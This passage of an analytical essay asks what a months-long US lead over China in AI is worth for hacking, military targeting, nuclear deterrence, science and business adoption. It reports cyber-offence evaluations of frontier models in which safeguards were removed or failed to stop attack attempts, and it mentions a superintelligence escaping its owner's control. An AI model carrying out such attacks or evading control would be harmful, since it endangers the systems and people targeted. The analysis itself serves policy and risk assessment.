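The simulated break-in supports the opposite conclusion. Kimi K3 failed nine times out of ten, but an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best models. A weaker model can make up for its lag by trying repeatedly, as long as failures have few consequences. They had none in the simulation, which had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and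 block the rest.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the institutes called all their results preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### When did the head start end?

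The date the head start ends depends on which attackers and abilities matter. Nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of similar strength, to the public. That would have ended the head start if the public could have used Fable 5 for hacking, but Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work. In an October test of a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards on the public version stopped all 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations at the first prompt. With the access Anthropic gives approved security testers, the same model completed 34 of 50. The test, which Anthropic ran itself, doesn't show how well the safeguards would hold up against someone determined to get round them.

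Safeguards allowed a company to sell a powerful model while reserving some of its abilities for defenders. They are less effective on an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can remove them.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. By the time of the Kimi K3 test, four publicly available closed models had completed the simulated break-in. On the most difficult tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models was longer. Kimi K3 clearly hadn't caught up after three months, and no Chinese model has been shown to match Mythos Preview's general ability since then.

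Anthropic now acts as though its findings will not stay secret for long. On 16 November it cut its disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. Developers will have that long to fix such flaws before Anthropic publishes the details, starting with those it reports in January 2027. The company explained that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). The ledger fits this explanation, as it listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. Part of the jump may only reflect record-keeping, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

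### Attacks with weaker models

Attackers were using AI agents before they had a model as good as Mythos Preview. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illicit resellers. On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI to target critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

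The British agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Many organisations leave known flaws unpatched or protect their accounts badly, and an attacker doesn't need the best model to exploit these weaknesses. A cheap model that can try thousands of targets may be more useful to criminals than a more capable one that costs more to run.

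This limits what any lead at the frontier can do for defenders. Mythos Preview's particular strength was finding flaws that nobody knew about. Most victims of the autumn attacks apparently needed simpler measures, such as installing existing patches. Even if the United States had been two years ahead of China instead of months, its lead would have done little for a hospital that hadn't updated its computers.

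Because access is resold, not every attacker was using a weak model. Some attackers also look for unknown flaws. Google has confirmed one case in which real attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw using an attack that AI had developed, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. In November, Google's researchers also found a server with an attacker's system for investigating flaws and turning them into weapons. So although the autumn evidence shows that trailing models are enough to do a good deal of harm, a stronger model could still add to it.

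VulnCheck argues from different figures that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It credits Anthropic's work with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws, and it knows of attackers using only two of them. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that attackers used no more flaws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although the number on record had risen sharply. But a successful head start would also keep attacks low, since defenders learned of these flaws first and could repair many of them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what attackers would have found if nobody had looked first. The first-half figures also predate the autumn rise.

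### Would a longer lead have helped?

Some defenders gained a lot from the head start. Mozilla repaired more flaws in one month than in the whole previous year, and did so before a comparable model was publicly available. Large companies with their own security teams probably gained in similar ways, though they have published much less about it. For open-source software as a whole, the gain was small compared with the number of flaws the models found. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

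More time would not have changed this much. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of known open-source patches rose by 532, or about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reported flaws that still had no known patch in November. With another six months of lead, they would have produced about 600 more patches. Doubling the number of people writing and checking patches would have added about as many in six months, without changing who had the best model. This calculation is crude, because some of the remaining reports are wrong or trivial and AI may soon write more of the patches, but maintainers were clearly short of people more than time.

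Anthropic could see early on that maintainers were struggling to keep up with its reports. In the first months, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, according to Techzine, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. It has since paid for help with sorting reports and encouraged partners to use the model to write patches as well as to find flaws. But users still have to install the patches, and people who run power stations or hospital equipment often can't restart their systems whenever an update appears.

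The other limit was access. Anthropic started with about 50 partners and added about 150 organisations in June, but it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It let in more of them in October, when it merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access. Wider access makes secrecy harder, because every new user is another way for the model, or a list of unpatched flaws, to reach an attacker. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, told IT Brew that his first reaction was that the project was "a big target".

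An attacker with the same lead would have faced fewer of these obstacles. Defenders have to repair thousands of flaws and persuade millions of people to install the patches, while an attacker can do serious damage with a few unpatched flaws. Anthropic argued in its *2028* paper that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The company was calling for tighter controls on China at the time, but the asymmetry between attackers and defenders is real. The low patching rate is therefore evidence of what a months-long lead is worth to defenders, but a poor guide to its value to an attacker.

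## Evidence from defence: from better models to military advantage

A hacker can use a better model on the day it becomes available, but an army first has to get the model onto secure networks, connect it to sensors and weapons, test the result, train people, change its plans and buy enough equipment to make a difference. A six-month lead in models can shrink or disappear at any of these steps.

### Weeks or decades

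Anthropic applies its forecast of "weeks, not years" to new capabilities such as coordinating drone swarms. It notes that China's armed forces are already buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate unmanned vehicles.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who wrote a book on how earlier technologies spread, disputes the figure. He says it comes from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. By contrast, electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than weapons.

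These timescales are for different tasks. A Ukrainian drone unit changes the software on weapons it already has in large numbers, and soon learns in combat whether the change worked. Ding's evidence is about rebuilding a whole military around a technology. "Weeks" is therefore plausible for a software update, but not for anything that needs new hardware or a new kind of unit.

Slow adoption doesn't automatically waste a lead. If both countries need five years to field a capability, the leader's forces still get it six months earlier. But a follower can cancel that lead by being six months quicker, which gets easier the longer the job takes:

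| Leader's fielding time | Fielding time that lets the follower draw level | Saving the follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | Impossible | – |
| 1 year | 6 months | 50% |
| 5 years | 4.5 years | 10% |
| 20 years | 19.5 years | 2.5% |

If the leader can field new capabilities in weeks, the follower can't make up a six-month lag in models by being better organised. But if Ding's timescale is right, almost any difference in organisation matters more than that lag.

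Experts disagree about which country is better organised to put AI to military use. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, argue that slow procurement and a culture that resists change hold the United States back. They think China's policy of civil-military fusion, which obliges companies to share technology with the armed forces, gives it a structural advantage. Ding's research suggests instead that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between industry and the military. To compare the two countries, we would need to know how long each military takes to field a new model, and neither Kahl and Mitre nor Ding gives a figure.

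### What happens to six months on the way

The American lead in AI can be lost before the models reach the armed forces. Kahl and Mitre wrote in November 2025 that national security agencies had no early access to the latest models. A month later, according to Foreign Affairs, the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees. But Benaich's *State of AI* (2026) reports that the US government blacklisted Anthropic early in 2026, at about the time American forces were using its Claude models in a war. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly ahead of China's Kimi K3 that summer, so a government that shuts out one of them depends on the other for its whole lead. China's armed forces, by contrast, can download Chinese open-weight models and run them on their own networks.

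The next step is to connect the model to sensors and weapons. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives the most direct evidence of what a better model adds at this step. In some tests, models wrote software to steer a simulated drone, watched it fly and revised the code over about a dozen launches. In others, they worked out where a photograph was taken, or where a social media user lived based on their posts.

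| Result | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| Hits on a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Flights that dropped payloads within 5 metres of a slow-moving target | 76% | 77% | 53% |
| Typical error in locating a photograph | 181 km | 37 km | 385 km |
| Typical error in locating a person's home from a week of posts | 22 km | 20 km | 26 km |

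Kimi K3 came out eight days before Opus 5, so the table compares what each country had at about the same time. The gap was very large for steering a drone into a moving vehicle and small for finding someone's home. To get 100 hits on moving vehicles, an army would need about 210 drones with Opus 5's software and more than 6,000 with Kimi K3's. For 100 accurate payload flights, it would need about 130 and 190. A country with more drone factories could easily make up for needing about 1.5 times as many drones, but not for needing almost 30 times as many.

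These results probably overstate the military value of the lead. No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys, as enemy vehicles usually are. Ukrainian drones can already fly the last few hundred metres to a target by themselves, using software that doesn't depend on the newest models and that a follower can buy or copy. Anthropic, which used the results to argue for keeping chip controls, also found that the trailing models mostly made mistakes that a human partner could help correct.

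Simulation doesn't replace tests with real hardware either, as Anthropic acknowledges. A better model can write the code faster, but the aircraft still has to be tested in bad weather and against jamming. The leader keeps its lead through this step if both countries test equally carefully, but the lead shrinks if the follower tests less. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the American forces to hurry. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

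A military can most easily lose six months in training and doctrine. Ding gives an example from OpenAI, where a team of three engineers built a product entirely with AI-written code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, and they had to redefine their jobs around supervising agents. An army would have to make similar changes in thousands of units.

How many weapons a country has depends even less on whether it has the best model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite earlier work by Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubted that countries could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, partly because military strength depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Until robots can build factories, a better model will add little to the number of drones a country can make that year.

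### A thousand targets in a day

The largest test so far of a frontier model in war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals to pick out possible targets and recommend weapons. Claude, the frontier model inside Maven, ranked the targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

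One of these was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that the analyst recorded them in a system unconnected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

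Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time for checks. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* also reports. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October he believed a human had made the final decision.

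The strike can be both a human decision and a failure in the use of AI. People approved it, but they were approving targets at a pace that only software made possible, and some of them apparently thought the software was checking the targets. After the strike, Palantir built tools that look for this kind of inconsistency, so such a check was probably feasible earlier.

The first day of the war shows that a military can use a frontier model in targeting on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence of how much speed the model added, because planners may have prepared many of the targets beforehand, and outsiders don't know how many the military would have hit without Claude. It also doesn't support the claim about weeks, because the system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Once such a system exists, though, its operators may be able to replace the model inside it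 quickly.

The war shows almost nothing about the value of a lead over China. Iran had no comparable system, and the United States had far better aircraft, missiles and surveillance. American forces might have done just as well with a model from six months earlier. A useful test would compare the same force using two different models, or two well-equipped forces whose models were a few months apart.

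A better model wouldn't necessarily have saved the school, either. The analyst's note was in a database the model wasn't connected to, so no model could have read it. The school had a website, which even an older model might have found if someone had asked it to look. As with software flaws, AI produced findings faster than people could check them.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

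Iran also had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, an army with much better technology still has to fear retaliation. Nuclear deterrence rests on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that this limits how far even a much stronger country can coerce a nuclear-armed rival. A decisive strategic advantage, which lets one actor dominate all others, would require removing that limit.

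Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove nuclear deterrence. In Situational Awareness, he expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines, hidden drones the size of mice to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which superior missile defence stopped about 99 per cent of 300 missiles. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let two through. Intercontinental missiles are also much harder to stop. Winter-Levy cites American plans to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

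Submarines are the main reason to doubt that a disarming strike would work. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment. Defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

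China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine. But the trucks can hide in tunnels and under bridges, and the defender can cover roads with netting or send out decoys. None of this requires advanced AI, so a country whose models are years behind can still protect its launchers.

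An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked or easy for hackers to disrupt. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions for retaliating if an attack has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, but an attacker couldn't test its methods on the real networks without risking war.

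Small chances of failure add up when an attacker has to destroy everything at once. Suppose a country has 6 missile submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 106 only about 34 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent sure of getting them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.99 per cent against each. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since one breakthrough might expose every submarine and one good decoy might fool every sensor. A president would also have to decide whether to trust an AI system's assessment that it had found every submarine and launcher.

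Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that defenders will have time to respond, and they accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. There is some precedent for a temporary advantage. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but it was never good enough to carry out a disarming strike.

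Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most concrete case that deterrence could fail. He argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented a disarming strike, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but if the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, defending would cost less than attacking.

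That example works only if costs fall a hundredfold. The tenfold fall he forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. His argument also depends on a very large lead. Suppose AI cuts costs tenfold at a steady rate over nine years, and the follower gets the same savings six months late. At any moment, the follower would pay only about 14 per cent more than the leader, which is hardly enough to overturn deterrence. Projects on this scale would also take years to build, and the rival's satellites could observe the construction. A lead of months could defeat deterrence only if AI produced a sudden breakthrough that needed little construction, which is close to what Aschenbrenner expects from the first superintelligent hackers.

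### Attacking before it is too late

A country that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack while it still has one. If D is the damage it would suffer under the leading country's domination, p the chance that waiting leads to that domination, and W the expected damage from attacking now, then attacking looks better when pD is greater than W. This can happen even if the leading country has no decisive weapon, as long as the other country believes one is coming.

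The United States seriously considered such an attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which sold services to AI companies and the Pentagon. They expect countries to treat a rival's attempt at superintelligence as a threat to their survival whether it succeeds or fails, because a superintelligence that escaped its owner's control would endanger everyone.

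They propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If one country saw a rival bidding for dominance, it would sabotage the rival's AI project, first by secretly degrading its training runs, then by open cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, neither would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to disrupt that this deterrence already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

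This would make a small lead worth very little. Sabotage that delays the leader by six months would erase a six-month lead, while erasing a two-year lead would take several such attacks or much more damaging ones.

But a country can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, and better algorithms are harder to see than huge data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms and chips to keep improving until frontier training no longer needs enormous sites, so they think this kind of deterrence could slow AI down but not stop it permanently. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that it also requires security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model but poor enough for rival governments to watch the project and disrupt it.

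MAIM also lacks a clear trigger for an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a model that does 60 per cent of a laboratory's research is not obviously different from one that does 50. Each government would have to guess where the other had drawn its line, and the line would move as models improved. AI already does a growing share of the research at American laboratories, and no government has publicly treated this as grounds for sabotage, so either MAIM isn't working yet or no laboratory has come near the line.

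The danger of escalation grows if the milder kinds of sabotage stop working. AI could help companies repair their software and detect intruders, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. Benaich reports that Iran bombed Amazon data centres during the 2026 war, but Iran was already at war. A first strike on American or Chinese territory to stop a training run could start a war between nuclear powers, perhaps because of a mistaken guess about what was inside the building. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under a system of mutual sabotage, and equally high if the United States races for unilateral control.

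### Superiority or parity

Supporters of American superiority in AI think a large lead would prevent war. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario for 2028, an "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression". Aschenbrenner thinks only a clear lead would let the democracies slow down when necessary and enforce safety rules on everyone else. A weaker country is less likely to start a war it expects to lose, as long as it also believes it can survive without fighting.

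An overwhelming advantage puts that belief at risk. China might accept being a year behind in models if its submarines and launchers were safe. It would have much less reason to accept the same gap if the United States were also building the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes. He expects a country in that position to build more nuclear weapons, prepare to launch them on the first warning, and attack the leader's satellites and chip supply. Some of these reactions could begin before the leader's new weapons worked, or even if they never did.

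Parity removes the fear of domination by a superior rival, but it creates risks when both countries are close to a breakthrough. Neither has time to spare for safety, and each may suspect that the other is about to pull ahead. Rushing could also make accidents more likely. Foreign Affairs warns that AI can misread data or mistake false signals for real ones, and argues that humans should keep control of nuclear early warning. Two equally matched countries could both ignore that advice in order to react faster.

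The state of each side's nuclear forces therefore matters more for stability than who has the better model. While both can retaliate, a six-month lead is unlikely to tempt either into a nuclear attack, and a modest American superiority is compatible with peace. If AI began to make a disarming strike possible, the most urgent agreement would limit the satellites, interceptors and other systems needed to carry it out. Pimpale thinks a country far ahead would have no reason to sign, because only its rival would gain. At parity, both countries would have a reason to sign, because each would have a deterrent to protect.

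## Evidence from science and the economy: frontier capability against wide adoption

Rivals lose when the leader in AI uses its models for hacking or war, but they may benefit too when it uses them for science. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results that its models had found, and anyone could read them, including its Chinese competitors.

### Three weeks from proof to re-proof

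One of the best documented results concerns matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers into a third. It makes up most of the computing that AI models do. For tables with n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large table reduces the total to about n^2.81. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.37.

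On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. On 24 November it released another proof, this one that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

Outsiders re-proved the October result within 20 days. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended it from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with ordinary division, and showed that OpenAI's technique could not go below 9/4. Eight days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) wrote out a fast method explicitly, where OpenAI had proved only that such methods exist. Two more proofs followed in November, one in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound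 for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) and the other in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026).

Readers also found results that OpenAI had not announced. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched for reusable ideas in the company's release of 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Xie used an intermediate result from one manuscript to prove a further theorem about the limits of simple circuits. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University found a bigger result in the November paper on matrix multiplication. By their analysis, one of the paper's intermediate steps answers a question about circuits that had been open since the early 1970s. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science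 problem*.

In July, Chinese models were more than seven months behind American ones on very hard mathematics, a longer lag than on most other measures, even though new knowledge in mathematics spreads within weeks. OpenAI could still find the next result first, as it did in November, but it kept little beyond being first. It said it would not even seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

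### Secrets, patents and laboratories

OpenAI might have behaved differently if the new method had been useful. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning its fixed overhead is too large for anyone to benefit from it in practice. Without any overhead, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 would cut the multiplications needed for tables with 10,000 rows from a trillion to a billion. A method that made the main operation in AI a thousand times more efficient would be worth far more than America's whole advantage over China in computing power, and a company that found one would have a strong reason to hide it.

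A lead is worth more when the leader can use a discovery without revealing it. A government that learned to break a rival's codes could read the rival's messages until the rival noticed. An AI company can use a better training method for months while its competitors see only the finished model, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning model. Competitors may find the same method themselves, so such a secret probably lasts about as long as the lead.

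Other discoveries are worth little without a laboratory or a factory. Researchers at PerturbAI and Scripps Research used thousands of OpenAI agents to analyse data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). The agents identified biological mechanisms that might explain the data, but scientists still have to test them. If testing takes two years, getting the hypotheses six months early is a modest advantage that a country with more laboratories could overcome.

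Patents are an exception. In most countries a patent goes to whoever files first and lasts about 20 years, so a lead of a few weeks could earn money for decades in medicine or materials. But a patent protects its owner only where courts enforce it, and patents don't cover mathematical theorems.

In November, OpenAI offered 200,000 researchers worldwide free access to its frontier models, according to its *Science* page. This spreads more of the scientific benefits of the lead outside the United States, although it also gives the company loyal users.

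### What twenty percentage points are worth

A small difference in capability can strongly affect whether a business uses AI. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent of the projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each succeeded on about 21 per cent.

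Suppose a company has 100 such projects and would pay a freelancer $1,000 for each. It lets an AI agent try first, which costs $20, and pays someone $200 to check the result. If the agent fails, the company hires the freelancer. The prices are invented, but the success rates come from the index.

| Who tries first | Attempts and checks | Freelancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
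| Agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time | $22,000 | $58,700 | $80,700 |
| Agent that succeeds 21% of the time | $22,000 | $79,000 | $101,000 |
| The same weaker agent, free of charge | $20,000 | $79,000 | $99,000 |

The better agent saves the company almost a fifth of its costs, while the weaker one costs slightly more than it saves. Making the weaker agent free would barely help, because most of the expense comes from checking its work and fixing its failures. Buyers therefore have good reason to pay for the leading model on tasks like these.

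A six-month lag may matter even more than this comparison suggests. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. If the odds of success have risen steadily since, the best agent six months before Fable 5.2 would have succeeded about 12 per cent of the time. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but progress on this index has clearly been fast enough that a few months make a difference.

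AI's effect on a whole business is less impressive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Releases may have grown less than coding because they also require other work, such as deciding what to build and testing it. If coding originally took 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times faster would increase releases by 30 per cent. Doubling the speed of coding again would bring the increase to only 42 per cent, and instant coding would bring it to 56 per cent. On these assumptions, a company whose AI model writes code twice as fast as its competitor's would release about 9 per cent more software. This calculation treats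 more coding activity as faster coding, an assumption that favours a larger estimate of AI's effect.

The two sets of evidence are compatible because the freelance projects are whole jobs done for a buyer, while coding is one step in a longer process. A better model is worth a lot when it can take over the whole job, and much less when people still do the slowest part.

### The case for wide adoption

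Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked what being six months ahead would change. Many people who study the economics of AI would answer "not much", because they think a country gains more from using AI widely than from having the best model. One version of this view is RAND's "diffusion marathon", a long process of adoption that RAND contrasts with the sprint to artificial general intelligence that many American security officials expect to end within a few years. Jeffrey Ding's history of earlier technologies also supports this view.

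Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes separate contests over models, computing power, global influence and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots. Kahl therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines. He already considered the difference between the two countries' best models marginal for drafting text, routine coding and customer service in January 2026.

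Eric Schmidt, a co-author of the proposal for mutual sabotage, and Selina Xu have pointed out that China focuses on applications. Similarly, according to testimony to Congress in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says China may be "years ahead" in deployment, citing its use of AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

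The most detailed figures come from Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, reports that more than 100 million people use ByteDance's Doubao chatbot every day, that Alibaba's Qwen models have over 700 million downloads, and that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. He also puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, much less than most test-based estimates.

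These figures show that many people and factories in China use AI or automation, but not how much they gain from it. People can download a model without using it, and many factory robots repeat fixed movements without a large language model. Qian's doubts about China's supposed strengths also apply here, since popular open models and plentiful electricity are not direct evidence of higher productivity. To show that China is years ahead, supporters of the adoption thesis would need to compare similar firms in the two countries.

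Graylin's best example of slow adoption is the US military. Approving a model for classified military work can take more than a year, and planners of the 2026 attack on Iran reportedly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If the reports are right, the government's delay was about three times as long as America's lead over China.

Wide adoption can also do harm. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) proposes measuring a country's success by its net benefits, the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By this measure, a country that installs unreliable systems everywhere could fall behind one that adopts AI more slowly but has fewer failures.

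### When capability drives adoption

The main reply to the adoption thesis is that businesses adopt AI when it becomes good enough. A government can promote a model that completes 12 per cent of freelance projects, but few companies will save money by using it. Once a better model pays for itself, companies may need little encouragement to use it.

We can roughly compare the two positions by treating a country's gain from AI as the amount of work on which it tries AI, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. On the freelance projects, a country with the 21 per cent model would have to try it on almost twice as much work to gain as much as a country with the 41 per cent model. On simple customer questions, the weaker model might succeed 93 per cent of the time and the stronger one 95 per cent, so the country with the weaker model could gain as much by using AI on about 2 per cent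 more questions.

So the disagreement is partly about how much valuable work the leading model can do that the follower's can't. As models improve, ordinary tasks stop counting as such work because every model can do them, and harder tasks take their place. A lead could therefore stay valuable for years, but for different work each year.

Graylin reports that in 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed almost every month. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming interchangeable. But programmers would hardly have kept switching unless they noticed and cared which model was better. Their behaviour suggests that a company gains customers quickly when it takes the lead and loses them just as quickly when another company overtakes it.

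### Chinese models inside American companies

Many American companies use Chinese models, and this has become some of the best evidence for the adoption thesis. Two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating this in April 2026 and published their findings on 20 November (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The committees questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

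Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day between guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). DoorDash spent at least $5,000 running each of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built its own coding model, Composer 2, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

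Price was a major reason. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small piece of text that developers charge for. The companies also wanted models they could modify, and Airbnb complained that closed ones offered "limited flexibility". Its chief executive had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). Airbnb's uses fit the arithmetic above, since many models can summarise a support call and a company has to pay for that task thousands of times a day.

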